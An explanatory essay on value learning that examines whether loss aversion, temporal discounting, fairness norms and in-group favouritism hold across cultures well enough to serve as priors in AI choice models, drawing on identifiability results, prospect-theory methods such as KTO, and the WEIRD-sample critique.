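# Do loss aversion, discounting, fairness norms and in-group favouritism hold across cultures well enough to guide value learning?

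## Inferring what people value from what they choose

Value learning is the task of inferring what a person or group values from their behaviour, usually their choices, so that an AI system can act on those values. Designers use it because values are hard to write down. For example, nobody has a ready formula for the reward that would teach a robot to scramble an egg (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drawing on earlier work). It is often easier to watch people scramble eggs and infer what they are aiming for. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, and economists have long used much the same mathematics to estimate preferences from choices.

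The method already works at scale. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) describe training chatbots on human preferences as similar in spirit.

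Most of this work uses "value" in a narrow sense. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. They worry that this reduces culturally situated ideas to binary choices. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about far more than their actions can ever show, so a system that learns from behaviour has to guess the rest from a small sample. Even in the narrow sense, inferring a value from a choice requires an extra assumption, as a very small example shows.

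### A refused bet

Suppose a woman gets a promotional offer on her phone to bet on a coin toss. If it lands heads, she wins a $30 voucher for a particular restaurant, and if it lands tails, she pays $20. She declines. Her AI assistant has a record of her refusal and should learn something from it, since it will book her a dinner next week.

She may have refused because she dislikes the restaurant, because she likes it but the thought of losing $20 puts her off, or because she misread the odds or hit the wrong button. If she dislikes the restaurant, the assistant should book somewhere else. If she fears losses, it can book this restaurant but should avoid a non-refundable deposit. If she made a mistake, it should disregard the refusal or ask her again.

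The refusal alone does not settle the matter, so the assistant needs a choice model, which is an assumed rule that links a person's values to their choices, errors included. What the assistant can infer depends on λ, the number of times more heavily she weighs a loss than an equal gain. If she makes no mistakes, she refuses a fair coin flip whenever the voucher is worth less than 20λ dollars to her. If λ is 1, her refusal means that she values the $30 voucher at under $20, so she probably does not think much of the restaurant. If λ is 2, it means only that she values the voucher at under $40, and she may well value it at the full $30. If the choice model also allows for mistakes, neither limit is firm, and the refusal only makes some explanations more likely than others.

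Offering her the same bet a hundred times would mostly help to rule out a slip. A hundred refusals could still come from a low opinion of the restaurant or from a strong fear of loss. Rawat and Rust call the general difficulty the identification problem, meaning that different sets of preferences can account for exactly the same behaviour. A different kind of evidence does help. If she later pays $25 for the same voucher in a shop, dislike is no longer a good explanation, and λ must be above 1.25 unless one of the two choices was a mistake. But an assistant cannot count on seeing such a purchase. The AI researcher Paul Christiano examined a more ambitious version of the plan, in which a system infers a person's preferences well enough to act on them with superhuman skill. That would require understanding how humans are biased, which looks very hard even with infinite data.

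The bet is invented, but value-learning researchers use similar examples. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one and both put their chance of getting a table there at about 50 per cent. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew everything about their tastes and beliefs would still get one of them wrong, because they differ in their attitude to risk. One can object that Kate values reliability more, so the two do not share the same values. The objection has some force, and it shows how easily the same behaviour can be attributed to either a person's values or their choice rule.

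An experiment in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the refused bet. Simulated users compared pairs of actions, with uncertain results, by a robot steering among pedestrians. Some of these users gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains and gave rare events too much weight. For them, a learner that assumed users weigh outcomes simply by their probability picked worse actions in new scenes than a learner that allowed for such attitudes. Tung and colleagues suggest that the simpler learner had mistaken fear of risk for a difference in what the users valued. With users who had no such fear, the simpler learner did better. Because every user was simulated, the experiment is evidence about how a mismatch between learner and user affects the robot's choices, but not about how real people choose.

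People's mistakes also make their values hard to infer. Researchers commonly assume that people choose nearly optimally, with some random error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this a big limitation when people are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. Human errors also tend to follow a pattern. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system could predict this person's smoking perfectly and still be wrong about what they value.

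Evans and colleagues also built an example in which changing the model of how people choose reverses the conclusion. An agent in a small simulated town eats at a donut chain twice and at a vegetarian café once. A standard learner infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. Their learner allowed for the possibility that someone heading to the café gives in to temptation when they see the donut shop. From the same three trips, it inferred a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, which is only slightly better than even.

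### Four regularities

Behavioural science is the obvious source for the content of a choice model. A choice regularity is a pattern in human choices that researchers report often enough to treat as a general feature of people. Four well-known candidates are loss aversion, temporal discounting, fairness norms and in-group favouritism.

Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The number λ from the voucher example is the loss aversion coefficient. A λ of 1 means that a person weighs losses and gains equally, and a λ below 1 indicates loss tolerance. Researchers usually measure λ with mixed gambles, which carry both a possible gain and a possible loss. *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame* gives the standard example, an even chance of winning $30 or losing $20 in cash. People typically refuse this gamble and accept only when the gain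 is about twice the loss, or about $40, which implies a λ of roughly 2.

Temporal discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it comes. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) uses as one illustration a choice between $500 now and $550 in 12 months. A person who takes the $500 is discounting the later sum by at least about 9%. Present bias is extra weight on rewards available now, beyond steady discounting, and it can make people reverse their preferences. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The wait is one day both times, so a steady rate of discounting cannot produce both choices.

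The ultimatum game, introduced by Güth and colleagues in 1982, is the standard tool for studying fairness norms, the shared expectations about what counts as a decent split. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive offer, so the proposer would offer almost nothing. But responders in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies reject an offer of $15 out of $100 about half the time, according to figures in *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*. A learner that assumed pure self-interest would have to conclude that these people don't value $15 or that they rejected it by mistake.

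In-group favouritism is treating members of one's own group better than outsiders. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, gave participants ten units of money, hypothetical in most countries, and let them pass any number to a partner, who received double. Each partner was a compatriot, a foreigner or someone of unstated nationality. Someone who passes five units to a compatriot and four to a foreigner, all else equal, is favouring the in-group.

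Interpreting a choice correctly is separate from approving of it, and favouritism shows this clearly. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of what brain science could contribute to safer AI, list people's preference for those close to them, by family, politics, gender or race, among the human flaws that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce. An assistant might need to assume some favouritism to make sense of its user's past choices and still have good reason not to practise it on the user's behalf. The voucher example raises a milder version of the same doubt. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish AI agents that act as their users' proxies, and should copy their attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude to risk the developers should set or tightly limit. A proxy would have to respect the woman's fear of losing $20.

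### How firmly to assume a regularity

Designers can build a regularity into a learner more or less firmly. A prior is a probability distribution over possible values or choice rules that the learner holds before it sees the data. An assistant might start with most of its probability on λ between 1.5 and 2.5, and some on 1 and on 4. If the woman then repeatedly accepts even-stakes bets, its estimate of λ falls.

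A universal constraint is a regularity that the designers fix in advance for everyone and that no amount of data can change. Suppose they set λ to 2 for all users, and a man who weighs losses and gains equally accepts the voucher bet. Because λ is fixed, the assistant has to conclude that the restaurant voucher is worth more than $40 to him, though he would have accepted the bet at any value above $20. In practice, a very narrow prior acts much like a constraint until a great deal of contrary evidence has come in.

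Whichever they choose, the designers need numbers estimated from samples of people. Each sample stands for a population, such as a country, its adults or a small-scale society. A hierarchical model can combine data from many populations by estimating individuals, populations and humanity together, so that each level informs the others. The available data are lopsided, however. The acronym WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) dates from 2010, when the review *The weirdest people in the world?* questioned broad claims about human psychology based only on samples from such societies. According to Henrich's encyclopedia entry *WEIRD* (2024), more than 90 per cent of experimental participants still come from the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries. Henrich also warns against lumping the rest of the world together as one "non-WEIRD" type.

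### A proposal to check the foundations

If an AI system's design relies on findings about people, those findings should be checked. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) proposed an organised effort to identify and replicate the key results in neuropsychology and neighbouring fields that bear on human values. It was written during the reproducibility crisis, when systematic attempts to repeat published studies had produced strikingly low success rates in several sciences. Because not every study can be repeated, the paper proposed concentrating on "linchpin" results, those whose confirmation would raise confidence in a whole body of work. Researchers would nominate studies on an open, wiki-style platform and debate them until they agreed on what to do. A follow-up, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018), reported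 that the team had opened a project to collect candidates on the Open Science Framework, a website for sharing research materials.

They cared because a system that starts with a more accurate picture of human goals may need fewer examples to learn the rest, and for a system that acts in the world while it learns, fewer examples mean fewer chances to do harm. In the voucher example, an assistant that considers any λ from 0.5 to 4 learns from one refusal only that the woman values the voucher at less than some figure between $10 and $80. If it can narrow λ to between 1.8 and 2.2, it can place that limit between $36 and $44 from the same refusal. This helps only if her λ is in that range. If it is 1, the assistant will reach a wrong conclusion about the limit faster and with more confidence.

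Sarma and colleagues mainly suggested starting with disputes about emotion, above all whether emotions come from inherited programs that evolution has conserved or are largely constructed through social inference. They also thought that replication would suit only some of the relevant research, and that workshops and journal debates would have to deal with the rest. They did not have loss aversion or ultimatum games in mind, so applying their argument to the four regularities extends it. The extension is natural, though, because all four are concrete enough to test and a choice model can use them directly.

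The extension also requires more than replication. Repeating a study on American students can confirm that American students refuse the $30 bet, but the assistant's user may live in Lagos. Losses might outweigh gains there too, but by so much less that an assistant using a λ of 2 would misjudge the user's preferences. Or people there might make similar choices for different reasons. Taking $500 now over $550 in a year looks like impatience where prices are stable. Where prices rise by more than 10 per cent a year, the later sum buys less, so even a perfectly patient person would take the $500 now. The question for each regularity is therefore whether its direction, size and meaning stay the same when the population changes.

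## How a choice regularity is built into a value learner

A value learner has to work out two things at once. One is what the person values, written θ (theta). For the woman who refused the voucher bet, θ is how much the restaurant voucher is worth to her. The other is how she gets from her values to her choices, written φ (phi), which covers her λ and how often she slips. The learner sees only her choices, c. Bayes' rule links the three:

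P(θ, φ | c) ∝ P(c | θ, φ) × P(θ, φ)

The last term is the prior. The middle term is the choice model, which gives the probability that a person with those values and that rule would choose as she did. The learner multiplies the two for every combination of θ and φ and rescales the products to add up to 1. Evans and colleagues use the same formula, but with one symbol for both the values and the choice rule.

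Designers can build a regularity such as loss aversion into a value learner in two places. They may include a loss-aversion parameter, λ, in the choice model, and they may use the prior to make some values of λ more likely than others.

A small calculation shows how much the prior matters. Suppose the voucher is worth either $15 or $30 to the woman, with even odds, and her λ is either 1 or 2. She picks the better option for her nine times out of ten. She would then refuse the bet with probability 0.9 in every case but one. If the voucher is worth $30 to her and her λ is 1, the bet is a good one, and she would refuse it only by mistake, with probability 0.1. She refuses. Later she accepts a cash bet that pays $25 on heads and costs $20 on tails, which is attractive at a λ of 1 and unattractive at a λ of 2. Three learners that differ only in what they assume about λ reach these conclusions:

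| Assumption about λ | Chance that the voucher is worth $30 to her, after the refusal | Same chance, after the cash bet as well | Chance that λ is 2, after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Informative prior, 80% on 2 | 45% | 28% | 44% |
| Left open, 50% on 2 | 36% | 17% | 17% |

The learner that fixes λ at 2 can't infer the voucher's value from her refusal, because at that λ she would refuse at either value. It also has to treat the cash bet as a mistake. The other two learners use the cash bet to revise λ, which changes how they interpret the earlier refusal.

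Even the learner that leaves λ open assumes a lot, most importantly that she usually picks what is better for her. Suppose it instead considers it equally likely that she picks the better option nine times out of ten and that she picks the worse option nine times out of ten. Every combination of voucher value and λ then predicts her refusal with a probability of exactly 0.5, so the learner learns nothing about either from her refusal. It could offer her a free $10 to see which type she is, but her answer would settle that only if the learner could assume she wants money.

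### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They call the choice rule a planner, meaning anything that turns a person's values into behaviour. They assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so any doubt that remains is not due to a lack of data.

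Take a tiny world with two situations. The woman refuses the voucher bet when someone offers it, and she accepts a free dinner at the restaurant. The sensible interpretation is that she likes the restaurant and dislikes risking $20. But four stranger ones fit her behaviour just as well:

- She wants nothing at all and simply behaves this way.
- She wants to refuse that bet and accept that dinner, as ends in themselves, and does so perfectly.
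- She wants to accept the bet and refuse the dinner, and always does the worst thing by her own lights.
- She dislikes the restaurant and enjoys risking $20, and always chooses as someone with the opposite values would.

Observed behaviour alone rules out no values, because a planner, the rule that turns values into actions, could ignore the values and produce that behaviour directly. An assistant also has no safe course of action. Drawing on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any course it takes, there are values under which it falls short of the best course by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

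Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the strange interpretations. Here, an explanation is simpler if a shorter computer program can write it out. Any explanation that fits must be able to generate the behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The first three strange interpretations come close to that minimum, because a programmer could write each one by adding a line or two to the program for the behaviour, such as "she wants whatever this program does". The last interpretation is the sensible one with a minus sign on the values and another on the planner, so the two are about equally simple.

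The sensible interpretation is probably longer than the first three, because it has to record which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The interpretation would have to include how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible interpretation is longer, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". The proofs also assume a programming language in which the small additions really are short. Someone could design a language that expresses the sensible interpretation in a single character, but they would have to know that interpretation beforehand. The problem of the minus signs does not depend on the conjecture, because if the sensible interpretation were very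 simple, its mirror image would be very simple too.

Evidence other than behaviour might help. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Calling makes sense if she wants money and goes by the odds. It also makes sense if she is in love with Bob, wants him to win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has that one holding. Someone who could inspect her thinking might find a step that computes the odds from the cards, which would suggest that she wants money. But this requires a further assumption about what the steps in a brain stand for.

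People constantly interpret each other, and they often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Their result is therefore compatible with successful value learning, but it shows that designers cannot leave φ completely open.

It does not show that they need loss aversion or any other finding from behavioural science. A modest assumption, such as that people prefer gaining money to losing it, is enough to remove the mirror image in the voucher example. The findings themselves rest on normative assumptions. A researcher who infers a λ of 2 from cash bets assumes that the participant wants to win and that $40 is worth about twice as much to her as $20.

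### What existing systems assume about people

The learner by Evans and colleagues, which reinterpreted the trips to the donut shop, follows the formula most closely. A reward that is d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steeply the agent discounts. This produces the reversal between $100 and $110 described earlier. If k is 1 and a step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, less than $100 today, but $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44, more than the $3.23 for $100 in 30 days. The designers chose the shape of this curve, known as hyperbolic discounting, in advance. The learner estimates k from the choices, together with the agent's values, beliefs and amount of random error. It also infers whether the agent discounts at all and, if so, whether it foresees its own temptations. Each of these starts with a flat prior over a limited range.

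Foresight changes the route an agent takes. An agent without it takes the shortest path to the café, passes the donut shop and gives in. The learner infers that the agent values the café more than the donuts, because it set out for the café, but only slightly more, because it gave in. An agent with foresight takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop. If that route passes a closed noodle shop, the agent may instead have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. In De Font-Reaulx's everyday example, a man who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the can.

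To check the learner, the researchers showed 50 people the three trips for which it gave the café a probability of 0.59. Of the 50, 54 per cent (±7 points) thought the agent preferred the café. The match is weak evidence about real preferences because the agent was simulated and the judges brought their own normative assumptions.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave robots a model of people that includes loss aversion. The model comes from cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people choose under risk. A gain of x counts as x^α, and a loss of x counts as −λx^β. Two further parameters give small probabilities more weight than they should have. The researchers fixed these forms and estimated all the parameters, including λ, from people's choices. They let λ take any value from 0 upwards, so the model also allows for loss tolerance,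 where losses count less than gains. In the main studies they pooled the participants' choices. For 17 people who played a maze game, they estimated each player's parameters separately, and the resulting models predicted play in a second maze better than models that assumed only random error.

These robots solved only half of the value-learning problem, because the researchers gave them θ, the value of each outcome in points or dollars, and they had to learn only φ. In one study a person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Ten people from Stanford built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. When the robot used prospect theory, it predicted this choice and got in their way less, and they finished sooner. But nobody could lose points with these payoffs, so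 λ played no part, and the improvement must have come from the powers and probability weights. The model's success is therefore not evidence for any particular λ. The online workers in the other studies all came from the United States.

A prior can be built into a neural network's starting weights instead of being a distribution over named parameters. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, started from a psychological model called BEAST, which has no λ. It combines an estimate of each gamble's average payoff with four tendencies, such as assuming the worst outcome and avoiding immediate regret. They used BEAST to generate predictions for tens of thousands of invented gambles, trained a neural network to reproduce those predictions, and then continued the training on real human choices. This second stage of training can override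 the assumptions taken from BEAST.

They tested this on 242,879 choices across 13,006 pairs of gambles. With one per cent of the training data, the network that started from BEAST had an error of 0.016, against 0.039 for a network that started from random weights. With all the data, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947 respectively. The prior therefore helped a lot when data were scarce but made almost no difference with the full dataset, as a prior should. The network only predicts what share of people will choose each gamble. Even perfect predictions would provide only the knowledge of behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann assume their learner starts with, and the learner would still have to separate values from mistakes.

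#### Loss aversion in the training of language models

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, brought prospect theory into the training of chatbots. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The method needs only answers that someone has marked as good or bad. For each answer it computes r, which measures how much more likely the model has become to give that answer than it was before training. It compares r with a reference point z₀, roughly the average shift across possible answers. The value of an answer is then

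- λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is good, and
- λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is bad,

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 and β sets its steepness. Training pushes these values up, so good answers become more likely and bad ones less so.

The reference point and the S-shape are fixed assumptions about how people value outcomes, but λ is not. The researchers quote the median λ of 2.25 from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments but replace it with two weights, λ_D and λ_U. Both equal 1 by default, so good and bad answers count equally, and users then tune them to the mix of examples. When the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the good answers in one test, they set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1. They chose 13.33 to make up for the missing data, not to reflect how people feel about losses.

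The researchers also tried other weights on a balanced dataset. Giving bad answers twice the weight of good ones, the setting closest to the human loss-aversion ratio, cut the score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 52.6 to 30.5, though a coding score rose slightly. These results show that KTO can work well without the human ratio, but the tests count correct answers, so they cannot show whether people are loss-averse. The researchers suggest giving bad examples more weight in tasks where avoiding harm matters most, such as preventing toxic output.

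Later systems have kept this approach. *MR-Align* (2025) reuses KTO to make models more factual. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) trains simulated robots on short clips of behaviour that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It describes the separate weights for safe and unsafe clips as reflecting loss aversion, but calculates them from the ratio of safe to unsafe clips and a tuning constant. With nine safe clips for every unsafe one and a constant of 1, an unsafe clip weighs nine times as much as a safe one, regardless of who labelled the clips.

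Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, add the other part of prospect theory, people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They can't feasibly measure how likely people think each of a language model's possible outputs is, so they assume that the distortion has the same shape as for money gambles. They acknowledge that the shape differs from person to person and aim for the typical one. This is a strong assumption about φ. Their experiments on instruction-following and mathematics test whether it makes training more efficient, but not whether it is true of the people who use the model.

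Some recent work does let people differ. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) describes training language models to act out invented personas, each with its own expected α, β and λ. The system in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) instead learns how much weight each simulated agent gives to several moral values. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which in its standard form assumes that the agent acts optimally, so agents can differ only in θ.

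Old estimates also remain in use. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulate games between humans and AI agents, model the humans with prospect theory, and list 2.25 as a typical λ. They intend the simulation as an early analytical framework and do not claim to predict real behaviour, so a value learner that used 2.25 would need better evidence for it.

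Estimating every parameter from scratch can also fail. *Seeing Through Risk* (2025) reports a prospect-theory model with a fitted λ of 0.71 and other parameters so odd that its predictions were close to random on most trials. A λ of 0.71 would normally indicate loss tolerance, but here it more likely reflects a failed fit. An informative prior would have made such a result less likely.

### An error, a value or a response to circumstances

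Suppose the learner has estimated φ correctly, and the woman gives losses twice the weight of gains. The assistant still has to decide how to treat her loss aversion. It could be an error that the assistant should help her correct. She might overestimate how much losing $20 would bother her, and be glad if the assistant accepted good bets on her behalf. It could also be a value, if losing really spoils her evening more than winning improves it. A plan that ignored this would serve her badly. Or she may be responding to her circumstances. If she has $25 left until payday, losing $20 means walking to work, and anyone in her position would refuse the bet.

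Where λ belongs in the model depends on which of the three interpretations is right. If λ reflects an error, it belongs in φ, and the assistant should remove it before acting. If it reflects a value, it belongs in θ, and the assistant should act on it. If it reflects a response to circumstances, it belongs in neither, and the choice model needs another input, such as her bank balance. In that case, a λ estimated just before payday would be wrong a week later.

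Circumstances can include the limits of the mind. Some researchers treat many biases as the result of making the best use of limited time and attention. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this idea solves the problem, because it seems extremely hard to work out in practice and because it assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

One research team can also treat the same behaviour in more than one way. Kwon and colleagues call the preference for the safer option a cognitive bias, yet their robot accommodates it by helping people build the stable tower. That is reasonable when the robot's job is to avoid interfering with people. An assistant that invested someone's savings would have to decide whether to accommodate the preference or correct it.

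More evidence can sometimes distinguish these interpretations. If the woman gets a large pay rise and then accepts the same bet, her circumstances probably explain the earlier refusal. If she still refuses, the refusal could reflect an error or a value, and further refusals will not show which. The assistant could point out that a hundred cash bets at $30 against $20 would leave her about $500 ahead on average, and ask whether it should accept them for her. Saying yes would suggest that her refusal was an error, while saying that the losses would still ruin her week would suggest that it reflected a value. But her answer may depend on how the assistant phrases the question. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

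Even if nearly everyone refused such bets, that would not show which of the three interpretations is right. Everyone might make the same mistake or dislike losing to the same degree, or most people might be short of spare cash. Differences between populations can be more informative, because they may correlate with a factor that is relevant under only one interpretation. If people with savings accept the bet and people without savings refuse it, wherever they live, circumstances become the better explanation.

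Endorsing a pattern is a further step beyond explaining it. The effect of social security numbers on bids is systematic, but hardly anyone who learned that their own number had raised their bid for a bottle of wine would want an assistant to keep bidding that way. Conversely, someone who weighs losses and gains equally is not making a mistake just because most people weigh losses more heavily. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that no description of what people do can establish what ought to be without a further premise.

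How common a pattern is may still matter. If it persists despite high stakes, long experience and a clear explanation of the alternative, it is harder to call it a mistake. But that evidence comes from what people do after they understand the choice, which a survey of first reactions in fifty countries would not show. A person's present wish also doesn't always settle what an AI should do. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless, and leaves the question open.

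Ideas about what counts as an error may also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence includes a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. Designers who sort people's habits into errors and values therefore also rely on some population's judgement, most likely that of their own.

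## How to test whether a regularity holds across populations

Estimates of λ are based on people's choices, and in behavioural science those people have usually been Western students. *The weirdest people in the world?*, a 2010 review by Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, cites a count of participants in leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007. Western industrialised countries supplied 96 per cent of them, including 68 per cent from the United States, but had only about 12 per cent of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67 per cent of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses. An American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

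A narrow sample does little harm if people are much the same everywhere. The review tested whether they are by comparing industrialised with small-scale societies, Western with other industrialised countries, Americans with other Westerners, and university-educated Americans with other Americans. It found differences in every comparison, and the people usually studied were often at one extreme.

The most surprising example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Researchers in the 1960s measured the illusion's strength in 16 societies. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, a stronger illusion than in any other group. San foragers in the Kalahari saw no illusion. The researchers suspected that growing up among square corners makes people susceptible to it. The review also found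 differences in fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and spatial thinking, and it cites a study in which the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon discounted the future ten times more steeply than WEIRD participants.

Other findings held up well. People in very different societies recognise the basic facial expressions of emotion, and they estimate quantities in similar ways even where their language has few number words. In all 37 populations of one study, men ranked a partner's looks as more important than women did. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan expect a full accounting to reveal many such similarities. But they argue that nobody can tell which findings are among them while nearly all the data come from one kind of society.

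A researcher could generalise from a narrow sample if there were good evidence that populations differ little in the relevant respect, or if the sample lay near the middle of the human range. For a value learner, the first condition would justify a narrow prior. The second would justify only the prior's centre, so the designers would have to find its width some other way.

### Objections to the critique

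Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010), a response from an anthropology blog, separates the claim that research participants come from a narrow group from the "more controversial" claim that this group is unusual. The counts establish the first claim. The evidence for the second depends on which comparisons researchers choose to make, and they may prefer to look for differences. The review itself reports finding no research programme designed to show that Americans resemble other Westerners, and suggests that few researchers would think one worthwhile. If so, similarities are underrepresented in published research, and WEIRD people may be outliers less often than the review implies. But this would not invalidate the differences that large projects found by running the same test in many places, as with the illusion.

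Another objection is that the label lumps unlike societies together. It combines five properties that don't always occur together (Singapore is rich and educated but not Western), and it makes it easy to treat everyone else as a single opposite type. Yet the review's own evidence shows that some of these other societies resemble Western ones in particular ways. In ultimatum games, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea were as willing as Americans to punish low offers, unlike most of the other small-scale societies in the study. When students could pay to punish others in a game about a shared fund, a Chinese sample behaved much like one from Zurich. Migratory foragers resemble Westerners in how easily they pick out a shape from its background.

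The review anticipates some of this. It calls its four comparisons "only a rhetorical approach", says they do not form a single scale, and takes no position on whether the differences come from culture, environment or genes. Henrich later warned against assuming a single "non-WEIRD" type. This matters in practice because a designer who corrects an American λ by adding a "non-WEIRD" average would be pooling people from Lagos, Osaka and a foragers' camp, and the result might fit none of them.

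Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agree that the imbalance in participants is highly detrimental, but they raise a deeper objection to the experiments themselves. They suggest that people in different societies may play economic games differently because they interpret the situation differently, not because of any deep psychological difference. Evidence in the review partly answers this. In almost half of the small-scale societies in one project, people became more likely to reject offers as these rose above an equal split, which American students do not do. Researchers tried hard to explain this as confusion but found no support for that explanation. That rules out one kind of misreading, but participants can understand the rules and still see the game differently from how the experimenter intended.

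A value learner faces the same problem. Suppose most betting offers that arrive by phone in some country are scams, and a man there refuses the $30 voucher bet because he doesn't expect to receive the voucher. He may not be loss averse at all (λ = 1). An assistant that attributed his refusal to loss aversion would be wrong about him, and so would a cross-cultural study that used such offers to measure λ.

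### Same direction, same size, same meaning

"Universal" can mean several things. Norenzayan and Heine sorted them out in *Psychological Universals* (2005), which asks whether a psychological process exists everywhere, whether people use it for the same purpose, and whether they rely on it to the same degree. The answers give four levels:

- Nonuniversals exist in some populations only. Doing sums on an imagined abacus is one.
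- Existential universals are available to people everywhere, but they use them for different purposes or in different situations.
- Functional universals serve the same purpose everywhere, but people rely on them more in some places than in others.
- Accessibility universals serve the same purpose everywhere, and people rely on them equally.

Conformity, for example, could be a functional universal but not an accessibility universal, because its strength varies between societies. In a classic experiment, people hear several others give a plainly wrong answer before giving their own. An analysis of such studies in 17 societies found that Westerners were less inclined than other people to go along with the group.

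A simple way to test the four regularities in a choice model is to ask whether their direction, size and meaning stay the same across populations. For loss aversion, the direction is the same if λ is above 1 in every population, and the size is the same if λ is close to the same number, such as 2, in each. The meaning is the same if people everywhere refuse a bet because of the extra weight they give to a loss.

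If an assistant knows only that λ is above 1, it can infer from a user accepting the voucher bet that the voucher is worth more than $20 to her. It can infer almost nothing from a refusal unless it also knows roughly how large λ is. Even a well-measured λ doesn't help if its meaning differs between populations, because the assistant would be applying it to choices made for other reasons. For example, two populations could both produce an estimate of 2, one because losses hurt and the other because people distrust the person offering the bet.

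A worldwide average cannot establish that a difference runs in the same direction in every population. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that women were slightly less patient than men on average. But women were less patient in only 68 per cent of the countries, and the difference was statistically significant in only 32 per cent. The gender difference in risk-taking was far more consistent, with women more cautious in 95 per cent of countries.

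Even a pattern that held in every population might not be part of human nature. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Universals*, traits that appear everywhere may partly reflect shared environments, or cultures that arrived separately at the same solution. Such a pattern could still serve as a good prior, but it might change if the shared conditions did. For example, if people everywhere refused bets because most had little money to spare, the loss-aversion coefficient λ could fall as they grew richer.

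### What makes a comparison fair

Falk and colleagues' Global Preference Survey shows how much work a fair comparison takes. It was part of the 2012 Gallup World Poll and covered countries with about 90 per cent of the world's population. It measures patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, positive reciprocity (the tendency to return favours) and negative reciprocity (the tendency to punish unfair treatment). The patience measure relies mainly on five hypothetical choices between money today and a larger sum in 12 months. Each answer determines the next offer, so the questions narrow down the point at which the person has no preference between the two, and can separate 32 levels of patience.

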